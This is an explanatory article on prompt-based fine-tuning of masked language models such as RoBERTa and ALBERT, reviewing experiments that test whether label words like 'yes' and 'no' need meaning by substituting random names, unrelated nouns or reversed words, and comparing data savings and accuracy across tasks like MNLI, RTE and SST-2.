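# Does prompt-based fine-tuning depend on the meaning of its label words?

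## How a language model is fine-tuned with a prompt

Prompt-based fine-tuning trains a language model to sort texts into classes. A language model is a neural network trained to predict words in a very large amount of ordinary text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples labelled by people, so that the model becomes good at one task, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. In the prompt-based version, the model does this task by filling in a blank. A researcher adds a few words with a gap in them to each review and picks one word to stand for each class, such as "great" for favourable and "terrible" for unfavourable. The model's answer is whichever of the two words it scores higher in the gap.

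The method needs few labelled examples, and a common explanation is that the added words describe the task. Researchers can test this explanation by replacing label words such as "great" and "terrible" with two first names, as long as each name always stands for the same class. Le Scao and Rush (2021) did this with random first names in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, and other groups have since tried many other substitutes.

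### One example, trained in two ways

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, use an example from a standard dataset. The premise is "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet," and the hypothesis is "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq." The task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning roughly that anyone who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis. This premise does not entail the hypothesis, so the correct class is "not entailment".

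In head-based fine-tuning, the older method, the model receives the two sentences one after the other, with a special marker in front. It computes a hidden state for the marker and for each word or piece of a word. A hidden state is a list of numbers representing that item in its context. In RoBERTa-large, the model used in many of these experiments, the list has 1,024 numbers. The researcher replaces the layer that predicts words with a new output layer, the head, which holds one vector for each class. To score a class, the model multiplies each number in the marker's hidden state by the matching number in the class's vector and adds up the products.

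The classification head starts with random weights. For a two-class task it adds 2,048 new parameters to RoBERTa-large, and Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) point out in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* that these are hard to learn from, say, 32 examples. The classes also have no names, so the model has to work out from the labelled pairs alone that the distinction concerns entailment and not, for example, whether the two sentences share a topic.

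Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the layer that predicts words. The researcher first rewrites the input with a pattern, which is the text placed around the input together with a blank. The pattern that Gao and colleagues use for entailment is very short. It puts a question mark after the premise, then the blank, then a comma and the hypothesis:

> No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet? \_\_\_\_, Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq.

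Next the researcher chooses the label words, here "Yes" for entailment and "No" for not entailment. The mapping from classes to label words is the verbalizer. The model computes a hidden state *h* at the blank. Its output layer already holds a vector for every word in the vocabulary, and the score of a word is the product of that word's vector with *h*. Out of tens of thousands of scores, the method keeps two and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

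> p(not entailment) = exp(w_No · h) / [exp(w_Yes · h) + exp(w_No · h)]

With more classes, the denominator has one term for each label word. The training loss for the example is the cross-entropy, which here equals −log p(correct class). If the model gives "Yes" a score of 4 and "No" a score of 3 before fine-tuning, p(not entailment) is about 0.27 and the loss is about 1.31. If training changes the scores to 3 and 4, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. Training makes many small changes to the model's weights, each in a direction that lowers this loss on some of the examples.

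The softmax runs over the label words only, so the scores of other words don't affect the classification. At the blank above, for example, a pretrained model might well give "But" a higher score than either "Yes" or "No" without changing the result. A word that would look absurd in the blank can therefore still serve as a label word, as long as it outscores the other label words on examples of its class.

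The two methods use almost the same arithmetic: both multiply a hidden state by one vector per class, apply a softmax and minimise cross-entropy. Both also usually update all of the model's weights. They differ in where the hidden state and the class vectors come from. Head-based fine-tuning reads the hidden state at the front marker and starts from random class vectors. Prompt-based fine-tuning reads it at a blank, in a text that resembles the pretraining data, and starts from word vectors learned in pretraining. In RoBERTa-type models, the output layer shares these vectors with the table that represents words in the input, as Kho, Kim and Kang (2023) note in *Boosting Prompt-Based Self-Training With Mapping-Free Automatic Verbalizer for Multi-Class Classification*.

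### Where the method came from, and why it seemed to save data

*Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, January 2020) introduced the method as pattern-exploiting training, or PET. Earlier researchers had given language models a written description of a task and let them attempt it without any training examples. Schick and Schütze combined such descriptions with ordinary training on labelled data.

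Their argument for doing so starts from three short restaurant comments. The first calls a pizza the best the writer has ever had, and is labeled A. The second says that better sushi is available for half the price, and is labeled B. The third, which has no label yet, calls the pizza average and not worth the price. The first two examples don't determine its label, since A might mean "about pizza" and B might mean "mentions prices". Anyone who knows that the task is to spot remarks about prices can immediately label it B. On this view, a description of the task provides information that would otherwise take many more examples to convey.

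In early results, PET was much more accurate than RoBERTa-large with a head when there were few training examples. On AG's News, which sorts news items into four topics, the model with a head reached 25.0 percent accuracy after training on 10 examples, which is chance level, while PET reached 87.5 percent. With 1,000 examples, both reached 86.9 percent. On MNLI, a harder three-way entailment task, PET led by 63.9 to 45.6 percent with 50 examples and by 85.3 to 73.1 percent with 1,000. This advantage does not come from the prompt alone. PET trains several models with different patterns, uses them together to label a large pool of unlabelled text, and then trains a final classifier, with a head, on the result. The baseline with a head did not use that extra text. Le Scao and Rush later dropped these additions to measure the effect of the prompt alone.

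*It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020), a follow-up that drew wider attention, applied PET to ALBERT, a model with 223 million parameters (adjustable weights), and compared it with GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Each model had 32 labelled examples per task. Averaged over the eight tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark, ALBERT scored 74.1 and GPT-3 scored 73.2. GPT-3 used in-context learning, which means that the examples were included in its input as demonstrations and its weights did not change.

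According to Webson and Pavlick, much of the literature assumes that prompts save so much data because they work for a model as instructions work for a person. A person who sees the two Iraq sentences and must respond 0 or 1, with no explanation, needs many rounds of trial and error to discover the rule, but can answer almost immediately when given the question in words.

Gao and colleagues give a more mechanical reason, which is that prompt-based fine-tuning adds no new parameters and narrows the gap between pretraining and fine-tuning. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) reason similarly that a prompt turns the task into a special case of the fill-in-the-blank problem used in pretraining. The instruction account and the format account can both be partly true, but they imply different results for strange label words. Using "cat" as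 the label word for entailment should remove much of the benefit if that benefit comes from the prompt's description of the task, but much of it should survive if it comes from the format.

### Changing the label words

A prompt can carry meaning in its pattern or in its label words, and the balance varies from task to task. In one example from Le Scao and Rush, the pattern carries much of the meaning. After a passage about posthumous marriage, the input continues "Based on the previous passage, can u marry a dead person in france?", followed by the blank. A reader could guess the task from that text without knowing the label words. In the Iraq example, the pattern supplies a question mark and a comma, and most of the hint about entailment comes from "Yes" and "No". Schick, Schmid and Schütze (2020), in *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification*,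 say that a label word should ideally suit the blank if and only if its class is the correct one.

To find out how much this matters, researchers hold the pattern fixed and break that condition in different ways.

| Label words | Entailment | Not entailment | What the model starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | yes | no | word vectors that suit the classes |
| Near-synonyms | true | false | similar meaning, different words |
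| Arbitrary | cat | dog | word vectors unrelated to the classes |
| Reversed | no | yes | word vectors that suit the opposite classes |
| Newly added tokens | RANDOM1 | RANDOM2 | random vectors, with no pretraining behind them |

Comparing near-synonyms tests whether a label word helps because of its meaning or because of something peculiar to that word. Webson and Pavlick compare "yes" and "no" with "true" and "false", among other pairs. For arbitrary label words, they use first names and common nouns, including pairs close in meaning and pairs far apart. Le Scao and Rush call their set of random first names a null verbalizer. Reversed words are a harsher test than arbitrary ones because the model has to overcome each word's association with the wrong label.

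Even an arbitrary label word such as "cat" has a vector learned in pretraining, and that vector may happen to favour one class slightly. Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel (2023), in *The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, remove this influence of pretraining by adding a new vocabulary entry with a random vector for each class. Names such as "RANDOM1" are for human readers; the model uses only the vectors. This method combines the random class vectors of head-based fine-tuning with the pattern and blank of prompt-based fine-tuning.

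All of these changes leave the training labels correct. When "cat" stands for entailment, it does so in every training and test example, so the model can learn a fixed rule. Labels assigned at random would leave no such rule. In a two-class task, reversing the words produces exactly the same training texts as flipping every label, but the scoring differs. With reversed words, "no" is the correct answer for an entailed pair, so a model that learns the reversal perfectly scores 100 percent.

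This distinction is easy to miss because a well-known result on in-context learning sounds similar. Webson and Pavlick cite Min and colleagues (2022), who found that models did about as well with incorrect labels on the demonstrations as with correct ones. Those labels were wrong, and the models' weights never changed, so the result is not direct evidence of what happens when a model trains on a consistent but meaningless mapping.

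### The tasks and the models

Seven tasks come up repeatedly in the experiments. Most of them belong to two collections of language tests, *GLUE* (2018) and *SuperGLUE* (2019).

| Task | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| MNLI | whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or neither |
| RTE | whether one text entails another, yes or no |
| CB | the same three-way question as MNLI, on short texts with an embedded clause |
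| BoolQ | the answer to a yes/no question about a passage |
| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct |
| WiC | whether a word has the same sense in two sentences |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative |

The datasets differ greatly in size, so the amount of "full training data" depends on the task. Le Scao and Rush had 250 labelled examples for CB and 392,702 for MNLI, while RTE has about 2,500. Papers often measure small amounts of data in shots, or labelled examples, but they count them differently. Webson and Pavlick's 32 shots are 32 examples in total. Gao, Fisch and Chen count 16 per class, which makes 32 on a two-class task and 48 on MNLI, which has three classes.

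Most of the early experiments use masked models such as RoBERTa and ALBERT. These models are pretrained to restore hidden words from the text on both sides, so the blank can sit in the middle of the input, as it does between the two Iraq sentences. GPT-3 and most current chatbots instead generate text from left to right and base each prediction only on what comes before it, so the question has to come before the blank.

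Otherwise the procedure changes little. *SALSA* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben Zaken, 2025) fine-tunes Llama 3.3, a left-to-right model with 70 billion parameters, by keeping only the scores of the class tokens at the answer position, applying a softmax and minimising cross-entropy. It trains about 103 million added weights instead of updating all the model's weights. Unlike the older prompts, its prompts define the labels. For RTE, the prompt asks whether the premise entails the hypothesis and then lists the permitted answers, with 0 for entailment and 1 for not entailment. A digit has no natural link to entailment, but the prompt provides one, whereas in the "cat" and "dog" experiments the model can learn the link only through training.

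### Final accuracy and speed of learning

A researcher can test whether the meaning of the label words matters by fine-tuning one copy of a model with "yes" and "no" and another with "cat" and "dog", repeating this with more and more training examples, and plotting the accuracy of each. If the two curves coincide, meaning affects neither the speed of learning nor the final accuracy. If the "cat" and "dog" curve starts lower and later catches up, meaning affects only the speed, and a large enough dataset makes up for the unrelated words. If the curves start together and separate later, meaning affects only the final accuracy. If the "cat" and "dog" curve starts lower and never catches up, meaning affects both.

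## The experiment that replaced label words with random names

Le Scao and Rush plotted curves of this kind for six tasks. They fine-tuned the same pretrained model with a head, with an ordinary prompt, and with a prompt whose label words were random first names. On MNLI, their largest dataset, the names slowed learning so little that the difference may be noise. On CB, their smallest, the names removed most of the benefit of using a prompt. The paper won an Outstanding Short Paper award at NAACL, a leading conference on language processing, in June 2021.

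### The set-up

Every run started from RoBERTa-large. The tasks were MNLI and seven from SuperGLUE: BoolQ, CB, MultiRC, RTE, WiC, COPA (picking the likelier cause or effect of an event) and WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to). For each task, Le Scao and Rush took training sets ranging from 10 examples to the full dataset and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each. Fine-tuning on little data gives erratic results, so they repeated every experiment four times. The whole study took 1,892 training runs.

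Le Scao and Rush tried all of PET's patterns, two or three quite different ones per task. The choice of pattern rarely made a significant difference. One pattern consistently outperformed the others only on BoolQ and WiC, and only with few examples.

In a companion article for the AI company Hugging Face, Le Scao explains how the pair chose their training settings, such as the learning rate. They adjusted the settings for the head-based model until it performed as well as a published baseline on the SuperGLUE leaderboard, then reused them unchanged for the prompted model. This procedure probably favoured the head-based model, if it favoured either.

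The null verbalizer replaces label words such as "yes", "no", "maybe", "right" and "wrong" with random first names. In the BoolQ question about marrying a dead person, the model might have to fill the blank with "Laura" for yes and "Kevin" for no. The passage, the question and the phrase "Based on the previous passage" stay the same, but nothing in them shows which name means yes. In this respect, the model before training resembles one with a new head. This part of the study excludes COPA and WSC because their answers are more free-form than a single word at a blank.

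The ordinary prompt and the null verbalizer differ only in their label words, so any gap between them measures how much the meaning of those words contributes. The gap between the null verbalizer and the head measures how much everything else about prompting contributes, including the pattern, the blank and the pretrained output layer.

### Measuring the benefit in examples

The gap in accuracy between two methods changes with the amount of training data, so no single data size gives a fair summary. Le Scao and Rush therefore compare the methods at equal accuracy and count how many more examples the slower one needs. They call the result the average data advantage. An invented example shows how to compute it. Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 examples, and that three models reach 60, 70 and 80 percent accuracy after training on these numbers of examples:

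| Accuracy | Ordinary prompt | Null verbalizer | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 110 | 210 |
| 70% | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| 80% | 400 | 500 | 1,000 |

Suppose also that the ordinary prompt rises from 60 percent with 10 examples to 85 percent with all 1,000, while the head rises from 50 percent to 80 percent.

The ordinary prompt and the head can be compared at accuracies from 60 to 80 percent, the range both models reach, since the prompted model is never below 60 percent and the head is never above 80. The horizontal distance between their curves is the number of extra examples the head needs to reach the same accuracy. It is 200 examples at 60 percent, 400 at 70 percent and 600 at 80 percent.

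The next step is to find the area between the curves inside the band, with straight lines joining the points. From 60 to 70 percent accuracy, the distance between the curves averages 300 examples over 10 points, for an area of 3,000. From 70 to 80 percent it averages 500 examples, for an area of 5,000. Dividing the total of 8,000 by the band's height of 20 points shows that the head needs, on average, 400 more examples than the prompt to reach the same accuracy.

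In symbols, let n_P(a) and n_H(a) be the numbers of examples that the prompted model and the head need to reach accuracy *a*, and let the band run from a_low to a_high. Then:

> average data advantage = [1 / (a_high − a_low)] × ∫ [n_H(a) − n_P(a)] da, taken from a_low to a_high

The same calculation over the same band gives the ordinary prompt an advantage of 100 examples over the null verbalizer, and the null verbalizer an advantage of 300 over the head. These add up to the prompt's advantage of 400 over the head because, at any given accuracy, the gap between the prompt's curve and the head's is the sum of the two smaller gaps, and averaging over a shared band preserves that sum. In this invented case, meaningful label words account for a quarter of the benefit of prompting, and the other three quarters remains when names replace them.

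The formula gives every point of accuracy the same weight, so a gain from 60 to 61 percent counts as much as a gain from 89 to 90. It would also be reasonable to give the last few points more weight, since they are usually the hardest to gain. According to the Hugging Face article, this weighting raises the advantage of prompting on CB and MNLI and lowers it on COPA and BoolQ, with no consistent effect across tasks.

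### What the names cost on each task

In the results below, P stands for the ordinary prompt, N for the null verbalizer and H for the head. A positive number means the method named first needed fewer examples. The last column divides the advantage of N over H by the advantage of P over H, which gives the share of the prompt's benefit that remains when the label words mean nothing.

| Task | P over H | P over N | N over H | Share that survives |
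|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3506 ± 536 | 150 ± 252 | 3355 ± 612 | 96% |
| MultiRC | 384 ± 378 | 74 ± 56 | 309 ± 320 | 80% |
| BoolQ | 752 ± 46 | 299 ± 81 | 453 ± 90 | 60% |
| CB | 90 ± 2 | 78 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 | 13% |
| RTE | 282 ± 34 | 404 ± 68 | −122 ± 62 | none |
| WiC | −424 ± 74 | −354 ± 166 | −70 ± 160 | no benefit to divide |

In every row, P over N and N over H add up to P over H, to within one example of rounding. On MNLI, for instance, 150 and 3,355 add up to 3,505. Each row contains only two measurements, and the third number follows from them, so this agreement is not additional evidence.

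Prompting was worth 288 ± 242 examples on COPA and 281 ± 137 on WSC, the two tasks without a null verbalizer. Overall, prompting did better on seven of the eight tasks, usually by a few hundred examples.

MNLI gives the clearest support for the claim that label words need no meaning. A model with a head needed about 3,500 more examples than a model with an ordinary prompt, and replacing the label words with names reduced that advantage by only about 150 examples. With a standard deviation of 252, the true reduction could well be zero. Even a reduction two standard deviations larger, about 650 examples, would be less than a fifth of the total advantage.

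On BoolQ, the benefit is split more evenly between the prompt itself and the meaning of its label words. Replacing those words with names reduced the savings by about 300 examples, or 40 percent, and both parts of the benefit are several times larger than their error bars. On CB, unlike on MNLI, most of the benefit depended on the meaning of the label words. Prompting saved 90 examples over a model with a head with the original label words, but only 12 with names. CB and MNLI are both three-way entailment tasks, so the type of question can't by itself explain why names did so much better on MNLI.

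On MNLI, the experiment found no clear difference between the number of examples needed with random names and with real label words, averaged over the accuracies that both models reached. People often summarise this by saying that random names match real label words. The two models may still differ in accuracy when trained on only a few dozen examples, and they may make different mistakes even when they are equally accurate. The Hugging Face article leaves open whether a prompted model reacts differently from a head-based one to adversarial examples, which people design to fool a model, or to text unlike its training data. The same question arises for a model trained with names.

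The band includes only accuracies that both models reach, so it leaves out any higher accuracies that only the ordinary prompt reaches. In the invented example, the climb from 80 to 85 percent doesn't count toward the comparison with the head. The data advantage therefore doesn't directly show whether names lower the accuracy a model reaches on the full dataset.

A lasting deficit on MNLI would probably still have raised the average, because learning curves flatten near their peak, where a small loss of accuracy corresponds to a very large number of examples. If prompts with random names needed 100,000 more examples over just the top 0.1 point of a 50-point accuracy band, that alone would add 200 examples to the average. The measured average of 150 ± 252 examples is compatible with only a very small deficit of this sort.

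### A roughly fixed saving

On the five tasks where informative words helped, replacing them with names was equivalent to losing between 74 and 404 examples. This loss varied far less than dataset size, whereas MNLI has more than 1,500 times as many examples as CB. The loss also did not rise steadily with dataset size, since it was higher on RTE than on the much larger MNLI.

It makes sense that the names would require a fixed amount of extra data. A model with "yes" and "no" has to learn to recognise entailment in the form that the dataset requires. A model with "Laura" and "Kevin" also has to learn which name goes with which class, but there are only two or three such links, however large the dataset is. Once the model has learned them, further examples can improve its classification of the texts just as they would with ordinary label words. Le Scao and Rush give a similar interpretation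 of their results, that with enough data the model seems to adapt to the verbalizer while keeping the benefit of the pattern.

The same saving in examples can correspond to a large gap in accuracy or almost none. In the invented example, the null verbalizer always needs 100 more examples than the ordinary prompt to reach the same accuracy. With 110 training examples, it reaches 60 percent, while the ordinary prompt reaches just above 70. With 500 examples, it reaches 80 percent and the ordinary prompt about 80.8. The gap shrinks from about ten points to less than one because the accuracy curves flatten as training examples are added.

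More generally, if the ordinary prompt has accuracy f(n) after *n* examples and names cause a fixed delay of *s* examples, the model with names has accuracy f(n − s). For large *n*, the gap is roughly *s* times the slope of the curve at *n*, and the slope falls as the data grows. Suppose that every doubling of the data adds five points of accuracy and that the delay is the 150 examples measured on MNLI. With 300 examples, the model with names is only as accurate as the ordinary prompt was with 150, so the gap is five points. The gap falls to about a tenth of a point with 10,000 examples and about three thousandths of a point with the full 392,702, which is too small for any test to detect. Real learning curves are less regular than this, and the delay need not stay exactly constant, but the gap will still shrink as the data grows for any curve that flattens.

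The disadvantage of using names was equivalent to losing about one example in 2,600 on MNLI, about a sixth of the dataset on RTE, and nearly a third on CB. A model trained with names on CB might have caught up after another few hundred examples, but the dataset has only 250, so we can't tell from CB whether the names only slowed learning or would have permanently limited performance.

Le Scao and Rush plot the low end of the MNLI curve separately. With little data, the model with ordinary label words does better, and the model with names closes the gap as examples accumulate. Results from another group suggest how much the choice of method can matter at these sizes. In *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-large on 16 MNLI examples per class, or 48 in total. The model with a head reached 39.4 percent, not far above the 33 percent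 expected from guessing among three classes, and the model with an ordinary prompt reached 66.5 percent. A delay of 150 examples would be about three times the size of that training set.

Someone with 48 labelled examples and someone with 300,000 could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same MNLI curves. The Hugging Face article says that the null verbalizer generally catches up with the ordinary prompt "even with a few data points". This fairly describes MNLI if 150 examples count as a few. It fits BoolQ less well, where the average delay was 299 examples, and it does not fit CB or RTE.

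### RTE, WiC and MultiRC

On RTE, prompting with random names did worse than a plain head. This null verbalizer needed 122 more examples than the head to reach the same accuracy (standard deviation 62), while the ordinary prompt needed 282 fewer. Meaningful label words therefore saved 404 examples, more than the whole advantage of prompting over the head. If the pattern and the blank always helped on their own, the null verbalizer should have beaten the head here, as it did on MNLI and BoolQ.

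The contrast with MNLI is odd because the two tasks require nearly the same judgment. The Hugging Face article lists as an unsolved problem why the same prompt is worth 3,500 examples on MNLI and only 282 on RTE. The measure may explain part of the difference, because RTE has about 2,500 training examples and so no method can show an advantage of 3,500 there. But that limit can't explain why the null verbalizer fell behind the head, and the study offers no tested explanation for that result.

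WiC is the only task on which the ordinary prompt did worse than the head, by 424 examples. PET's creators had already found prompts ineffective on this task. More surprisingly, the ordinary label words also did worse than the names, by 354 ± 166 examples, and the names did about as well as the head. Taken literally, this would mean that meaningful label words hurt performance.

A more cautious reading is that WiC is hard for these models and that the curves may not separate cleanly. When Logan and colleagues tried WiC with 16 examples per class, every method scored close to chance, and they left the task out of their results. If two curves both stay near chance for hundreds of examples, a lucky run can greatly shift where one of them first reaches, say, 55 percent, so the horizontal distance between them partly reflects luck.

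On MultiRC, the head-based model never learned to do better than giving the most common answer every time. Its accuracy hardly rose, and the band it shared with the prompted model was too narrow to use, so Le Scao and Rush measured over the full range of accuracies instead. For accuracies the head never reached, the experiment shows only that it needed more examples than were available, so the Hugging Face article treats the MultiRC result as a lower bound. The 80 percent share in the table is the ratio of two such numbers, each with an error bar about as large as the number itself, so it is weak evidence.

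### Best runs, average runs and error bars

Each point on the published curves is the best result a method achieved with that amount of data or less. Suppose four runs with 100 examples score 71, 70, 68 and 55 percent, and four runs with 200 examples score 70, 69, 69 and 52 percent. The curve shows 71 percent at both sizes. The averages, which include the poor run at each size, are 66 and 65 percent.

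This choice is sensible because, as the Hugging Face article explains, fine-tuning sometimes fails outright with either method, and a few failures can distort an average. The article adds that the choice has little effect on the data advantage apart from making it less noisy. The paper's appendix supports this for the central MNLI result. When Le Scao and Rush used averages, the ordinary prompt's advantage over the null verbalizer was 185 ± 307 examples, still indistinguishable from zero.

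On two other tasks, using averages instead of best runs had a large effect. The prompt's advantage over the head on RTE fell from 282 examples to 72 ± 71, and its 424-example deficit on WiC became an advantage of 447 ± 190. The finding that prompts don't help on WiC therefore holds only for the best runs. This could happen if the head produced a few good runs on WiC and many failures. A researcher who can train several models and keep the best one may care more about the best run, but the average is more relevant to someone who trains only once.

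Le Scao and Rush estimated the error bars by leaving out one of the four head runs and one of the four prompt runs, recalculating the advantage for each of the 16 possible combinations, and taking the standard deviation of the 16 results. Any two of these combinations share most of their runs, so their results are more alike than those of two independent repetitions of the experiment would be. For a simple average of four runs, this method gives a standard deviation about 1.7 times too small. The correction for a best-so-far curve is harder to work out, but the narrow error bars on CB, ± 2 and ± 1, probably make the results look more certain than they are.

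The loss from using names on MNLI, their advantage over the head on MultiRC and their disadvantage against the head on WiC are all smaller than one standard deviation, so these estimates are uncertain. The uncertainty on MNLI barely affects the argument, because the loss is small compared with 3,506 examples anywhere within the error bar. On MultiRC and WiC, the results don't establish whether the names or the head did better.

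All these results come from one model, RoBERTa-large. A model with a different vocabulary and pretraining history might need more or fewer examples to associate a name with a class. Some evidence suggests that the general shape of the curves carries over to other models. Webson and Pavlick trained ALBERT on RTE and found that a prompt helped most when examples were few, and that the prompted and head-based models reached similar accuracy on the full 2,490 examples. But they used ordinary label words, so their results don't show how quickly ALBERT would learn with names. Logan and colleagues tested random tokens as label words on both RoBERTa and ALBERT, but only with 16 examples per class, where a delay of a hundred examples or so would hurt most.

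## When examples are few, label words matter

On the tasks where ordinary label words helped, Le Scao and Rush found that models using random names instead needed 74 to 404 more examples to reach the same accuracy. Many people who fine-tune with prompts have fewer labelled examples than that. If the gap were the same at every level of accuracy, a model using random names would have learned almost nothing after 32 examples. Experiments with 30 to 50 examples mostly fit this prediction on entailment but not on film reviews, where "cat" and "dog" came within about a point of "great" and "terrible".

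### Entailment with a few dozen examples

Webson and Pavlick ran the most detailed comparison, on RTE, the two-way entailment task. They kept the pattern fixed and fine-tuned ALBERT with many pairs of label words, on 4 to 256 examples in total. In the 2022 revision of their paper, they repeated each run with four draws of training examples. They used the same draws for every pair of words, so a lucky draw could not favour one pair over another.

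With 32 examples, using "yes" for entailment and "no" for not entailment gave a median accuracy 22.2 points higher than the reverse. The first version of the paper, from 2021, used eight samples of 30 examples each and gives medians for whole groups of label words. The figures below are for patterns that describe the task correctly, such as "Are we justified in saying that" followed by the hypothesis.

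| Label words | Examples of pairs | Median accuracy on RTE, 30 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Yes and no | yes/no | 71.1% |
| Near-synonyms | true/false, positive/negative | 59.9% |
| Arbitrary | cat/dog, cake/piano | 55.2% |
| Reversed | no/yes, false/true | 54.9% |
| None (model with a head) | – | 53.8% |

RTE has 277 evaluation texts, and always giving the more common answer would be right on 52.7 percent of them. With so few texts, an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about three points. The bottom three rows are all within that distance of 52.7, so these models had learned little or nothing about entailment. Arbitrary and reversed words both failed, but the experiment can't show which was worse.

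Accuracy improved slowly with more examples. With 64 examples, many arbitrary pairs still struggled to reach 60 percent accuracy, and the first version of the paper reported the same even with 100. Near-synonyms such as "agree" and "disagree" did not catch up with "yes" and "no" until 256 examples. Webson and Pavlick's text gives no figure for the arbitrary pairs at 256, so it doesn't show whether ALBERT's delay on RTE is as long as the 404 examples that Le Scao and Rush measured with RoBERTa.

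The kind of arbitrary word, whether a name, a noun or a very common word such as "the" or "a", made no consistent difference. Webson and Pavlick also tried stating in the pattern what each label word meant. With "Can we infer that" and the hypothesis, "cat" and "dog" reached a median of 52.2 percent. Adding "Say cat if we can and dog if we cannot", which would tell a person what "cat" stands for without any examples, raised the median to 53.4 percent, still chance level.

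However, the paper's preliminary runs contain an exception. They include three patterns, each with several pairs of label words, again with 30 examples. The first word of each pair stands for entailment.

| Pattern | Informative pair | positive/negative | Mary/John | 0/1 | B/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it guaranteed true that [hypothesis] \_\_\_ | 71.3% (yes/no) | 62.8% | 60.3% | 58.1% | 59.4% |
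| It is \_\_\_ to be true that [hypothesis] | 69.9% (likely/unlikely) | 71.7% | 59.6% | 56.7% | 61.4% |
| It \_\_\_ be true that [hypothesis] | 69.7% (must/might) | 69.1% | 63.2% | 69.5% | 68.8% |

In the first two patterns, arbitrary words lowered scores by about 10 points. In the third, "0" and "1" did as well as "must" and "might", even though they produced ungrammatical text such as "It 0 be true that". "B" and "C" scored less than a point lower. These are only a few preliminary runs, and Webson and Pavlick offer no explanation for them. The runs do show that arbitrary label words can succeed on RTE with 30 examples.

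### Film reviews with 32 examples

Gao, Fisch and Chen tested "cat" and "dog" as label words on SST-2, the film-review task. They added "It was \_\_\_." to each sentence and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 32 examples, 16 per class. They used another 32 labelled examples to choose the training settings and when to stop training. They averaged the results over five random draws of examples.

| Positive / negative | Mean accuracy on SST-2 | Standard deviation |
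|---|---|---|
| great / terrible | 92.7% | 0.9 |
| good / bad | 92.5% | 1.0 |
| cat / dog | 91.5% | 1.4 |
| dog / cat | 86.2% | 5.4 |
| terrible / great | 83.2% | 6.9 |
| None (model with a head) | 81.4% | 3.8 |

The arbitrary pair lost only 1.2 points with "cat" as the positive word, but 6.5 with "dog" as the positive word. Gao, Fisch and Chen don't know why "cat" works better. The gap between the two orders is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, though five draws are too few to establish it firmly.

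Anyone who picks two unrelated words cannot know in advance which order will work better, so the average of the two orders, 88.9 percent, is a fairer estimate of what arbitrary words achieve than the 91.5 percent for "cat" and "dog". That average is 3.8 points below the accuracy with "great" and "terrible", and it keeps about two thirds of the prompt's 11.3-point lead over the head. Accuracy with "dog" and "cat" also had a larger standard deviation because it depended much more on which 32 examples the model received. This matters to someone who trains only once.

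The same paper has a second test on SNLI, an entailment dataset with the same three classes as MNLI. With 16 examples per class, the usual words, "Yes" for entailment, "Maybe" for neutral and "No" for contradiction, gave 77.2 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 60.6 percent when Gao, Fisch and Chen moved every word to a wrong class, so that "Maybe" stood for entailment, "No" for neutral and "Yes" for contradiction. They did not try unrelated words on SNLI, so the paper doesn't show whether "cat" and "dog" would have failed on entailment.

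### Ten random words for each class

Schick and colleagues tried random label words on four tasks, with RoBERTa-large and 50 labelled examples in total. For each class, they drew ten words at random from 10,000 common words in the task's texts. They scored each class by averaging the scores of its ten words. They compared the results with those from words PET's creators had picked by hand, and with those from a model with an ordinary head.

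| Task | Classes | Head | Random words | Hand-picked words | Loss from random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News (topic of a news item) | 4 | 82.1% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 2.9 |
| Yelp (stars given in a review) | 5 | 44.8% | 49.3% | 60.0% | 10.7 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 3 | 45.6% | 49.2% | 63.9% | 14.7 |
| Yahoo (topic of a question) | 10 | 52.5% | 47.0% | 66.2% | 19.2 |
| Average | | 56.3% | 57.2% | 69.1% | 11.9 |

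Hand-picked words beat the head by 12.8 points on average, and random words beat it by 0.9. The 0.9-point lead may not come from the prompt. Both prompted versions used the full PET method, here with 10,000 unlabelled texts per class that the head did not have, and Schick and colleagues suspect that this extra text explains the lead.

On MNLI, the prompt with random label words kept about 20 percent of its accuracy advantage over the head, and some of that may come from the unlabelled text. Le Scao and Rush found that it kept 96 percent, but they measured the advantage in examples saved. The two results are compatible because random words delayed learning by about 150 examples in their experiment, which is three times the size of this training set.

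Using ten words per class may also have made the task harder than using one. Averaging ten scores gives the same result as scoring a single word whose vector is the average of the ten:

> (w₁ · h + … + w₁₀ · h) / 10 = [(w₁ + … + w₁₀) / 10] · h

If the word vectors vary independently, the typical difference between two classes' averages is √10, or about 3.2, times smaller than the difference between two single words. The same change in the hidden state then separates the class scores by only about a third as much, so the hidden state must change more for the model to become equally confident. But averaging also makes an unlucky start, like that of "dog" and "cat", less likely.

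### Why "cat" and "dog" worked for reviews and failed for entailment

The two experiments with "cat" and "dog" differ in several ways. Gao, Fisch and Chen trained RoBERTa on film reviews, while Webson and Pavlick trained ALBERT on entailment. So the success on reviews could come from the words, the model, the ease of the task, or how well the pretrained model could already separate the classes.

The words themselves can't be the reason, since both groups used the same pair.

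The choice of model is also unlikely to be the main reason. RoBERTa did badly with meaningless label words on entailment too, on MNLI with 50 examples and on RTE, where Le Scao and Rush measured their longest delay. RoBERTa and ALBERT also get similar results on RTE with ordinary label words. Gao, Fisch and Chen got a mean of 69.1 percent from RoBERTa with 32 examples, and Webson and Pavlick got a median of 71.1 percent from ALBERT with 30 examples, using instructive patterns with "yes" and "no".

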